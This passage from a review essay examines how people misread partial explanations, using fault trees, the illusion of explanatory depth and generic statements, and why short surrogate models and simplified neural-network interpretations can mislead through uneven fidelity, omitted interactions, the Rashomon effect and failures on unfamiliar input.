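One group that saw a shortened tree assigned only 14.0% to the last branch, "all other problems". They should have moved 39 percentage points to that branch but moved about 6. The rest went to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. A third group, whose tree left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, should have assigned 61.1% to "all other problems" but assigned 22.7%.

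Expertise reduced this error but didn't eliminate it. When Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with car mechanics, the mechanics increased their estimate for the last branch by only about half as much as they should have. The mechanics knew about the missing causes, such as ignition faults, but gave them too little weight.

This could happen for several reasons, not all of which support the premise. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of causes they can't see (availability). They may think of a missing cause but count it under a visible branch, such as an ignition fault under "other engine problems" (ambiguity). In that case they haven't overlooked it. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Credibility is closest to the premise because it involves a belief about what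 the tree covers.

None of the groups treated the tree as complete. People who saw the first shortened tree thought it left out 14.0% of failures, compared with 7.8% for the full tree. They knew that something was missing but greatly underestimated how much. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was split in two, so dividing an explanation into parts could also distort their judgement.

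In the fault-tree experiments, people at least had a category for whatever was missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave their 1,261 American participants no such reminder in *The illusion of information adequacy*. The participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up. It could merge with another school or stay separate and hope for rain, and both options had risks. The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the three arguments for one side only.

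People who saw about half of the information rated it just as adequate as people who saw all of it did. The average rating was about 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference between the groups was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). They also considered themselves equally competent to decide. But their recommendations depended heavily on which half they read. Compared with people who saw all of the information, those who read only the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely to recommend it, and those who read only the opposing case were 32 points less likely. People with half of the information were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

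People rated the shortened version as highly as the full one, as we would expect if the premise is correct. This replicates similar results from an earlier experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, who preregistered both experiments. However, the same team ran both, and both used the same dilemma about merging schools.

The result is less decisive because the scale combined ratings of how sufficient, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy the information was. Removing three arguments doesn't make the others less believable or relevant, so participants had little reason to lower any rating except sufficiency. Participants also didn't claim to know everything. When asked whether they still had questions about the school's situation, they answered near the middle of a 100-point scale on average, and the average was similar whether they had seen half of the information or all of it.

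The researchers expected people to stick to their first opinion after reading the other side's arguments, and most did. But enough changed their minds that the groups ended up recommending a merger about as often as the control group, so this prediction failed. The partial account had misled people but hadn't made them resistant to the missing information. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that opinions changed easily because nobody already had strong views about the imaginary school.

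### When one cause lowers belief in another

People may also overlook causes because they already have one that seems sufficient. Causal discounting means believing less in one possible cause of an event after learning about another. This is often correct. Suppose that a sprinkler runs on 30% of nights and that it rains on 20%, with neither affecting the other. Either one always leaves the lawn wet, and nothing else does. The lawn is then wet on 44% of mornings:

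P(wet) = 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44

When the lawn is wet in the morning, the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.3 / 0.44, or 68%. If the owner then learns that it rained, the rain fully accounts for the wet lawn, and the probability falls back to 30%. The owner is right to lower the probability that far, but would be wrong to conclude that the sprinkler didn't run.

Discounting is a mistake when an event needs both causes. If lightning starts a forest fire only when the leaves on the ground are dry, learning about the lightning is no reason to doubt that the leaves were dry. Hilton, whose work Miller reviews, therefore distinguishes discounting from backgrounding, in which a speaker leaves out a cause but still accepts it as one. The usual explanation of the Challenger disaster leaves out the oxygen around the shuttle, though nobody doubts that it was there.

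When one factor explains a short model's prediction, discounting the others is sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. Suppose a reader knows that the Florida rule list predicts arrest for someone, and then learns that he is a 19-year-old man. His age and sex account for the prediction, so the reader has less reason to suspect a long criminal record, but would be wrong to conclude that his record is clean. The New York formula adds up the contributions of a flat's features, so discounting the bathrooms would be a mistake. Each one adds $350,000 to the predicted price, even if floor space accounts for most of it.

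People can often tell these cases apart. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found in 2001 that people readily distinguish a cause from the conditions it depends on. But they seem to need a reminder that other causes exist. In 1983 Rumain and colleagues told people that if it rained, the lawn was wet, and that the lawn was wet. Many concluded that it had rained, which follows only if nothing else wets the lawn. When the researchers also mentioned a sprinkler, far fewer people drew that conclusion. The first group had treated the one cause they were told about as the only one, although everybody knows a lawn can get wet in other ways.

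People also draw conclusions more cautiously when reminded of the conditions that a cause depends on. People who hear that a lightning storm leads to a forest fire, and that there was a storm, usually conclude that there was a fire. They are less willing to do so after someone mentions that the leaves must be dry. Cummins and colleagues showed in 1991 that prompting people to think of such conditions themselves also makes them more cautious. People know enough to correct the mistake, but they don't always use that knowledge unprompted.

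Thorstad and Wolff (2016) staged a real event with a misleading apparent cause. Participants were in a lift with a man who moved his hands apart three times as the doors were closing, and each time the doors opened again. The man was working with the experimenters, and an accomplice outside was pressing the call button. Most participants later said the man had made the doors open, and one compared it to magic. When asked how far they had felt this "for a moment" and how far they "ultimately concluded" it, participants reported weaker belief on reflection. Without the man in the lift, they might have thought of a call button or an electrical fault.

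Once people have settled on an explanation, they may also forget how uncertain it was. Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, argues from a series of experiments that people who predict from an explanation treat it as either true or false and ignore its probability. Suppose a mechanic is 70% sure that a car won't start because of its battery. When predicting whether a new battery will help, the mechanic should allow for the 30% chance that something else is wrong. A mechanic who treats the battery as certainly at fault ignores that chance, even if they considered other causes a minute earlier. They would then act much as if they believed the explanation was complete.

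### Overestimating one's own understanding

People also miss gaps in their own knowledge. They think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing how the item worked, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way.

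Participants first rated their understanding near the top of the scale. Their ratings fell after they tried to write an explanation, and fell further after the test question. After reading the expert's explanation, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the result.

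Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in novice and expert adults. *Too humble for words* calls the drop in ratings a consistent finding, and describes how Sloman and colleagues extended the work to political policies. The cause of the drop is less certain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. If participants understood the first question this way, some may have accurately rated their knowledge of how to use the device.

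This illusion is only indirect evidence for the premise, because participants judged their own knowledge before they had read any explanation. It does show that people can feel they understand something while missing most of the steps, and that they find the gaps when they have to produce the steps themselves. A short explanation could create the same feeling, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure doesn't test this. Their participants read the expert's account at the end, and it lowered their opinion of what they had known before.

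### How far the premise holds

The evidence supports the claim that people underestimate how much a partial explanation leaves out, especially when nothing prompts them to look for what is missing. To say that they treat it as complete is too strong, because they give single-cause explanations low ratings for completeness and allow some room for causes that a list omits. The fault-tree experiments are the best evidence for the underestimate because they measure the error against a known answer. Gehlbach and colleagues add that people can feel adequately informed after reading only one side of a case.

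The weaker claim is enough for the rest of the argument. A reader who thinks 14% of the causes are missing when the true figure is 47% will rely too much on the listed causes, even though they know the list is incomplete.

None of these experiments used a predictive model. A reader would be right to think that the four lines of the Florida list are the whole model, but badly wrong to think that they fully explain why people are arrested again. To test the premise on short models, an experimenter would therefore have to ask people separately what they think the explanation leaves out about the model and what they think it leaves out about the causes of the outcome.

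## How explaining leads people to overgeneralise

If the third premise of the argument about short models is right, people apply the few causes they know about to cases and questions where those causes do not hold. This does not follow just from underestimating how much an explanation leaves out, since someone who does that may still use the explanation cautiously.

People can overgeneralise by applying a pattern to a case that doesn't fit it, as a child might expect a penguin to fly because birds fly. They can also use a pattern to answer a question outside its scope, for example by using the New York formula to work out how much a new bathroom would add to a flat's sale price.

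Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, use a broader definition, which counts any claim that leaves out a relevant qualification as an overgeneralisation. "Healthy nutrition increases life expectancy" is an example, because it ignores people with food intolerances and people who eat too much healthy food. They argue that some overgeneralisation of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can check every qualification. If 100 people each differ in some way that might matter, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide them into those the claim fits and those it doesn't. The narrower definition suits the premise better, because a person can state a rule loosely and still handle its exceptions correctly.

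Even under the narrower definition, overgeneralising can be reasonable. If a pattern holds for eight cases out of ten and nothing distinguishes the other two, applying it to all ten is the best anyone can do. Overgeneralising is more clearly a mistake when people have information that would identify the exceptions and don't use it. A good test therefore gives people a pattern with exceptions and another way to get every answer right.

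### Learning with two exceptions in ten

In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder ran two experiments like this. In the first, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle came with a list of five features. One was its colour, which was different for every vehicle. Another suggested a cold climate for Daxes, such as heavy insulation or driving on glaciers, and a hot climate for Kezes, such as light insulation or driving in jungles. The number of doors, the transmission and the seat covers did not help with sorting. People could therefore get everything right by memorising the ten colours or by noticing the link with climate.

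For half the participants, the climate pattern had no exceptions. For the others, the experimenters swapped the climate features of one Dax and one Kez, so the pattern was wrong for two of the ten vehicles and only the colours were always reliable. The experimenters chose a new pair at random in each round, so nobody could learn the pattern and then memorise two fixed exceptions.

Participants had up to ten seconds to classify each vehicle. They then saw the correct answer and studied the vehicle for another seven seconds, while half of them had to explain aloud why it might belong to its category and the other half said whatever they were thinking. They repeated all ten vehicles until they classified every one correctly in a single round or had completed 15 rounds.

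When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never managed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

In later tests that showed one feature at a time, the explainers made fewer mistakes than the other group about climate features and more about colours. When a colour indicated one category and a climate feature indicated the other, the explainers were more likely to choose the category indicated by the climate feature. They did this even when the pattern had no exceptions, though it did no harm in that case.

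A request to explain might itself suggest that there is a pattern to find. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns* (2011), raised this objection to a preliminary version of the vehicle experiment. To address it, they told the comparison group that they would have to explain later. Both groups then had the same reason to expect a pattern, but only one was explaining while it learned.

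The second experiment in *The Hazards of Explanation* used this solution. Its 164 participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity and which rarely did. Each person had a picture, a name, an age, a personality trait, a university subject and a home on the East or West Coast. The pictures and names were enough to identify everyone. Age and personality also formed patterns. Some participants saw that younger people and extraverts rarely gave, while others saw the reverse, so existing beliefs about who is generous could not explain the results.

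The experimenters created exceptions by swapping the ages of two people and the personality traits of another two, so each pattern failed for two people out of ten. Participants went through all ten people five times, guessing each time before seeing the answer.

Explaining made no difference to the number of mistakes when the patterns held for everyone. When there were exceptions, people who explained made about half a standard deviation more mistakes. They did reliably worse on the exceptions, as early as the second round and still in the fifth. They also did slightly worse on people who fitted both patterns, though that difference could be due to chance. Williams and colleagues suspect that explainers who met an exception to one pattern switched to the other instead of giving up on patterns.

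These experiments provide good evidence of overgeneralisation because they had correct answers and a comparison group. There were also only two possible answers, so a mistake about an exception always matched what one of the patterns predicted. The evidence that explaining did harm mainly on the exceptions is weaker, because a direct test of whether it did more harm there than elsewhere narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). It is also unclear how long the harm lasts. In the 2011 version, which had one pattern and four rounds, it shrank with practice.

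### Why asking "why" has this effect

Williams and colleagues base their account on a philosophical theory that to explain something is to show that it is an instance of a general pattern. For example, Bob has a cold because he caught germs from someone else, and germs make people ill. On this theory, an explanation is better if its pattern covers more observations. If people want this from an explanation, asking them "why" will lead them to look for broad patterns. For example, "The blue one is a Dax" is enough to classify the blue vehicle, but it doesn't explain why the vehicle is a Dax.

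A rival account is that explaining makes people try harder or pay more attention. Under both accounts, explaining should help when there is a reliable pattern. They differ when the pattern has exceptions, because a learner who was only trying harder should notice that the pattern fails and use the colours instead. The harm in the vehicle and charity experiments therefore counts against the idea that explaining affects learners only by increasing their effort.

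The same search can be very useful. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. An obvious rule about body shape (square for glorps, round for drents) worked for six of them. A subtler rule about feet worked for all eight. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat ones. The table shows how many people reported the foot rule in each of three experiments.

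| What the comparison group did | People who explained | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thought aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studied freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Paying attention to the feet was not enough to find the perfect rule. The people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, but they tended to name particular shapes, such as triangles, while explainers were more likely to say "pointy". The explainers also didn't seem to have guessed from the instructions that such a rule existed. In Williams and Lombrozo's third experiment, explainers put the chance that one feature could classify every robot at 38% on average, and the others put it at 42%.

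The one advantage of describing was that people who described the robots were later better at recognising most of them. This may be because describing helps memory, not because explaining harms it, since explainers remembered the robots about as well as people who thought aloud or studied freely. But in the vehicle experiment, explainers learned less about the colours than people who thought aloud.

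Explaining can correct an overgeneralisation or cause one, depending on whether the cases have a pattern that covers them all. The robots had such a pattern, and explaining led people away from body shape, a rule with exceptions. In the first robot experiment, only 14 explainers settled for body shape, compared with 40 describers. The vehicles and donors in the later experiments had no such pattern, and people who explained kept looking for one or kept using a pattern that failed.

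Other researchers have found similar trade-offs. Williams and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Needham and Begg in which people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems did better than people who memorised them at solving similar problems, but worse at remembering the originals. In a 2009 study by Kuhn and Katz, students who had practised explaining causal claims were more likely to defend such claims with a possible mechanism and ignore relevant data. Williams and colleagues also point out that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy, because a learner who takes every exception seriously may abandon a pattern that is mostly right.

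### What is wrong with an exception

An exception could make an explanation seem worse because the explanation now makes a wrong prediction, or because it is no longer simple and general. In *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, Kon and Lombrozo tried to separate these possibilities using eight imaginary creatures, four that ate flies and four that ate crabs. Snouts pointed up on all the fly-eaters and down on all the crab-eaters. Habitat was easier to notice but less reliable, since only three of the four fly-eaters lived on land and only three of the four crab-eaters lived in water.

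In one version, nothing marked the two creatures that broke the habitat rule. In the second version, both were green newborns in a nest, so people could predict every creature's food from its habitat if they remembered that newborns were the exception. If people object to exceptions only because they cause wrong predictions, explainers in the second version should have been content with the habitat rule and less likely to find the rule about snouts.

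After the learning phase, participants rated explanations on a seven-point scale. They preferred the snout explanation to the habitat one by 2.39 points when nothing marked the exceptions and by 1.22 points when the exceptions were newborns. Exceptions seem to lower an explanation's rating less when people can predict them. The remaining gap could mean that people also want an explanation without exceptions, as Kon and Lombrozo think. But the habitat explanation in this comparison didn't mention newborns, so people may have rated it lower for being wrong about them.

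The results on learning are also inconclusive. Across the two versions, people who explained were more likely to find the snout rule than people who wrote down their thoughts. Among only those who saw the newborns, Kon and Lombrozo found no statistically significant effect in either experiment. Explainers may sometimes settle for a rule with predictable exceptions.

This matters for rule lists, which often consist of a rule and its exceptions. The Florida list, for example, predicts no arrest for people with three or fewer prior offences, except for some people aged 18 to 23. A reader who wants one pattern that covers everyone might remember the number of offences and forget the age exceptions.

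### Ducks lay eggs

People also tolerate exceptions in ordinary language. "Ducks lay eggs" is a generic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* describes as a generalisation about a kind that carries no information about how many members have the property. Most people consider the statement true, although only adult female ducks lay eggs. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* reports that adults in one experiment accepted generics of this type 85% of the time, compared with 96% for generics such as "tigers have stripes", which are true of nearly every member. In the experiment behind *Do Ducks Lay Eggs*, participants even judged false statements such as "all ducks lay eggs" to be true, though less often than the generic versions.

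In 2010 Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman compared how much evidence people need to accept a generic with how widely they apply it. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Some participants read what percentage of an imaginary species had a property, for example that 30% of lorches had purple feathers, and judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. The percentages ranged from 10% to 90%. Other participants read only the generic and estimated what percentage of lorches had purple feathers.

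People who read the generic statement that lorches have purple feathers estimated, on average, that about 95% of lorches had them. Other people were told what percentage of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether the statement was true. The percentages at which they accepted it averaged about 70%, but the lowest percentage they accepted could be well below that. For example, someone who accepted the statement at 50%, 70% and 90%, and rejected it at 10% and 30%, would average 70%. A typical participant may therefore have accepted the statement when about half of lorches had purple feathers, while someone who heard only the statement would assume that nearly all of them did.

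The scoring method alone doesn't produce this gap. When Cimpian and colleagues used statements with "most", such as "most morseths have silver fur", the two averages were about the same. The gap seems to arise because a generic statement doesn't specify a proportion and people assume a high one.

Cella and colleagues found the gap again in four studies with 665 people, for imaginary groups of people as well as for animals. Other participants, who learned about three members of each group and heard no generic, expected people to vary more than animals, so hearing a generic seems to override that expectation. However, their supplement also describes a sample of 101 online workers without the recruitment site's top qualification, in which the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

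Memory may widen generalisations further. Peters and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Sutherland and colleagues in which people tried to memorise statements about imaginary animals. On average, they misremembered 63.5% of the statements with "many" as generics, and they made this error more often than the reverse. Someone who reads that many lorches have purple feathers may remember only that lorches have purple feathers. Peters and colleagues caution that this experiment and Cimpian's used only Western participants and fictional kinds. They also note that people don't generalise from everything they see, since meeting several people who contradict a stereotype often doesn't change it.

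People also take exceptions into account when judging generic statements, but they discount an exception more readily when it merely lacks the property than when it has a different one. In *The role of exceptions in children's and adults' judgments about generic statements*, Simmons and Gelman (2025) asked 560 adults and 141 children aged 5 to 11 to judge statements such as "Wugs have blue horns". Each statement came with six animals, some of which didn't match it. Both age groups were less likely to accept the statement if the other wugs had red horns than if they had no horns, whether or not the alternative stood out.

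### How far a rule resembles a generic

None of these studies used rules from a predictive model, so any comparison with short models is an inference. A rule such as "if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest" applies without exception to everybody who meets the condition, so it is not a generic about the model. But a reader may turn it into a generic about people, such as "people with more than three prior offences get arrested again", which doesn't give the proportion who do.

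The rule doesn't give the proportion either. It reflects only what happened in the majority of past cases, so the same rule could appear whether 55% or 95% of the people it covers were arrested. If readers treat it as they treat generics, they will assume a figure near the top of that range. When the true rate is close to half, they would then overestimate the risk for most people the rule covers.

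There are also reasons to expect less overgeneralisation from rules. "More than three prior offences" is a precise condition, whereas people have to decide which ducks the word "ducks" refers to. A model can also include the proportion, as Rudin's scoring system does by giving a risk of re-arrest for each total score. The results for "most" suggest that including the proportion would help, at least while the reader remembers it.

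### Explanations people produce and explanations they receive

The main limit of the learning experiments is that participants came up with the explanations themselves, whereas a person who reads a short model receives a pattern that an algorithm has already found. If explaining causes overgeneralisation by making people search for patterns, it may have much less effect when they are given the pattern. Williams and colleagues predict that asking learners to explain could have no effect if they have already been taught the general pattern well.

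In *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, Brockbank and Walker (2022) tested how explaining affects learning. Participants saw eight fishing lures, each made of two shapes, and learned which had caught fish. One broad rule fit all the results: the successful lures had a pointy shape at the bottom. After each result, some participants explained it and others described the lure. They then stated the best rule they had found and rated six rules written by the experimenters. Explaining helped people think of the broad rule, but it made no difference to how they rated the experimenters' rules.

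This suggests that explaining a model's predictions wouldn't make readers more attracted to its rules. It doesn't show whether readers would apply those rules too widely, because the correct rule about lures had no exceptions and participants could see all the results while rating it. Explaining can also affect how people use a rule they already have. Brockbank and Walker describe research in which explaining improved people's performance on statistics problems even when they had already received the correct procedure.

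Readers may also come up with their own explanations for a model's rules. Someone who learns that a model predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences may ask why, and decide that some people are habitual criminals. That explanation is broader than the rule, and the reader could apply it to a person with two offences or to a different kind of crime. The reader would then be in much the same position as the people who explained why someone gave to charity, except that most readers of a model never find out which of their conclusions were wrong.

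The research on generics avoids this limit because its participants were given statements written by someone else. Readers also seem to interpret real generics broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, participants thought that scientific conclusions applied more widely when they were written as generics than when they were in the past tense or included words such as "might", although they found the past-tense versions more credible. But a broad interpretation is not necessarily a mistake. If someone reads that lorches have purple feathers and guesses that 95% of them do, there is no true figure to check the guess against, whereas the people who misclassified the donors had seen the correct answers.

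## What a short model leaves out

Even a careful reader, who remembered every condition and never applied a rule beyond its wording, could draw false conclusions from a short model because of what the model omits.

### One fidelity figure for many kinds of case

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a large, unreadable model and explains it with a one-rule surrogate, which predicts approval for people who earn more than £30,000 a year. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 are salaried and 100 are self-employed. The rule matches the model's decision for 95% of the salaried applicants (855 people) but only 40% of the self-employed (40 people). It matches 895 of the 1,000 decisions, so its overall fidelity is 89.5%.

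Overall fidelity is always an average of this kind. If *w*₁ is the first region's share of the cases and *F*₁ is the surrogate's fidelity there, and so on for *k* regions, then

*F* = *w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*F*ₖ

For the bank, this is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

The rule is wrong about six in ten self-employed applicants, though someone who knew only the overall figure would expect it to be wrong about one in ten. For the self-employed, assuming the opposite of what the rule predicts would be more accurate. The overall figure would be the same even if the rule's 105 errors included every self-employed applicant and only five salaried ones.

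Average fidelity also depends on who applies. If more self-employed people apply and the two groups become equal in size, average fidelity falls to 67.5% (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40%), although neither the rule nor the model has changed.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in real data on incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They used four popular methods to fit surrogates to two kinds of complex model, then compared fidelity between groups defined by sex or race. The average difference between groups reached 7%, and fidelity for the worst-off group was up to 21% below the overall figure. Giving more weight to neglected groups when fitting the surrogate narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them.

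Uneven fidelity can also make an unfair model look fairer. Suppose the bank's model approves 60% of salaried applicants and 30% of the self-employed, a gap of 30 percentage points. The rule could approve 61% and 50% and still have the fidelity described above, so anyone who judged the model by the rule would see a gap of only 11 points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, counting wrongful approvals as positive and wrongful refusals as negative. Here the rule's approval rate is 20 points too high for the self-employed and 1 point too high for the salaried, so the rule understates the gap by 19 points.

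### Features that depend on each other

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose asking for a large loan raises the model's estimate of an applicant's default risk by 2 percentage points if the applicant has savings, and by 20 if not. A linear formula without interactions has only one weight for loan size. If 90% of applicants have savings, and large loans are equally common in both groups, the best-fitting weight is 3.8 points (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20). That is nearly right for applicants with savings and about 16 points too low for applicants without savings.

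Interactions can even cause a formula to leave out a feature that matters. If a large loan raised the estimate by 10 points for half of the applicants and lowered it by 10 for the other half, the best weight for loan size would be zero. The formula would omit loan size, although loan size affected every applicant's estimate.

A single weight can't represent a curved relationship between a feature and the outcome. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of predicting reoffending from age. The risk should fall with age and then level off, but in a linear formula it has to keep changing at the same rate. Rudin recommends generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve to each feature and are still short enough to read.

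Leaving out interactions doesn't always make a model less accurate. Rudin quotes Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac and tried to capture interactions with small adjustments for overlapping groups of customers. None of these adjustments improved on a single scorecard in tests, and that scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. This is good evidence that the interactions mattered little overall. But test performance is an average, so an interaction that affected only a few customers would barely change it.

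A surrogate can also use one feature in place of another that is correlated with it, as with race and criminal record in the re-arrest example. Suppose the bank's model approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else. Half of the applicants own a home, and 90% of owners have a high income, compared with 10% of tenants. A surrogate with the rule "approve home owners" then has a fidelity of 90%, though the model never uses home ownership. The rule gives the wrong answer for well-paid tenants, so in a city where most well-paid people rent, it would reject most of the people the model approves.

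Methods that score each feature's influence have to deal with correlation too. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods all simulate the removal of features and measure what changes. Most models need a value for every feature, so many of these methods fill the gap with values from other cases. Suppose a method keeps the fact that an applicant owns a home and removes her income:

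- If it fills in incomes from all applicants, the model approves half the time, and home ownership gets no credit.
- If it fills in incomes from other home owners, the model approves 90% of the time, and home ownership seems to add 40 points.

The lower figure reflects what the model uses, and the higher one reflects how home ownership helps predict the model's decision. Covert and colleagues favour filling in values from similar cases, which they argue is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. A reader who sees "home ownership: +40" without knowing the method could easily conclude that the model checks whether applicants own a home.

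### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Data often fail to single out one best model. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a certain type whose error is within a small tolerance ε of the best:

{ *f* : error( *f* ) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

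Suppose one rule uses income to predict whether borrowers will repay, another uses years in their current job, and each is right about 900 borrowers out of 1,000. If the rules are never wrong about the same borrower, they disagree about 200 of them. Even if both rules reject an applicant, she would learn from one that she needs a higher income and from the other that she needs to stay in her job. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this case, in which models reach the same prediction on different grounds, from the question of how many near-optimal models there are.

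Recent work has found the effect beyond simple tables of data. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) studied models that predict actions in autonomous driving. According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), models in that study that performed about equally well gave significantly different explanations for the same predictions. This second paper also demonstrates the effect in systems that make a series of decisions. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a smaller example, the "Rashomon quartet", in which four models have almost identical performance on an artificial dataset but very different explanations. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that the effect also matters for scientific conclusions, since researchers often use a model to decide which variables are important.

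Rudin argues that people rarely have to give up accuracy for simplicity when outcomes are noisy, as reoffending and loan repayment are. Complex models then perform worse on new cases, and many different models end up about equally accurate, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Rudin reasons that some of these models are probably simple. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph.

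When many models predict well, an accurate short model is likely to exist, but other models are also likely to give different explanations for the same predictions. Hoadley found that every credit model with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well in tests, so adding or removing a characteristic within that range did not reduce performance.

One response is to look at the whole set of good models. Computers can now list all the good sparse decision trees for a dataset, which Rudin says would have been practically impossible in 1984, when Breiman and colleagues published an early method for fitting trees. Rudin's group has developed a method that fits many good models to many resampled versions of the data and reports a range for each variable's importance. A variable that matters in almost every good model is a safer basis for a conclusion than one that appears in a single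 tree.

### Simplified stand-ins for neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks often replace part of a network with something simpler and interpret the simpler version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these simpler versions still match the original network on unfamiliar input.

In one study, researchers trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings made from 20 types of bracket. The network had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( [ ]", for example, the right closing bracket is ")". A Transformer uses information from earlier positions through attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key).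 The network draws more on positions whose keys better match the query.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways. The first reduced the keys and queries to the few dimensions that captured most of their variation. The second replaced each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster. The researchers computed the dimensions and clusters from 1,000 training strings. The third method, which used no data, made the network attend only to the best-matching position.

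On new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training, a four-dimensional stand-in made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the stand-in often made different predictions. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original was about 75% accurate. An eight-dimensional stand-in did worse, failing at depths of 11 and 12, which the original handled well. The stand-in that attended to a single position matched the original on everything except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied the low-dimensional stand-ins would therefore have underestimated the original, while someone who studied the single-position one would have slightly overestimated it on deeper strings.

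The simplified keys and queries seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplified versions to more varied data might help, but also that a feature can be important on unfamiliar input and still account for too little variation for the simplification to keep it.

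They found a similar gap in larger networks that had learned to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions of these networks matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for tasks such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

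### Later tests on unfamiliar input

Newer tools have the same weakness. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for features that show whether a language model recognises a question as answerable. On new topics, these features ranged from almost useless to better than classifiers trained directly on the network's activity.

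Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation for the gap. Unfamiliar text changes the main directions in which the network's activity varies, so a dictionary learned from familiar text no longer lines up with them. They realigned dictionaries using about 2,000 unlabelled samples of the network's activity on the unfamiliar text, which took less than three seconds for each of two small language models. The realigned dictionaries generally matched or outperformed ones retrained on far more data. This supports the idea that part of the gap comes from the data used to build the explanation, and that people can reduce the gap if they know the input has changed and have samples of the new activity.

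A reader also can't tell from a good fidelity score whether an explanation combines two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task. They scored each circuit on how well it reproduced the full network's behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. A circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, so the network apparently uses a different mechanism for each. When the researchers mixed the two tasks and looked for one circuit, the result contained both mechanisms but still scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task.

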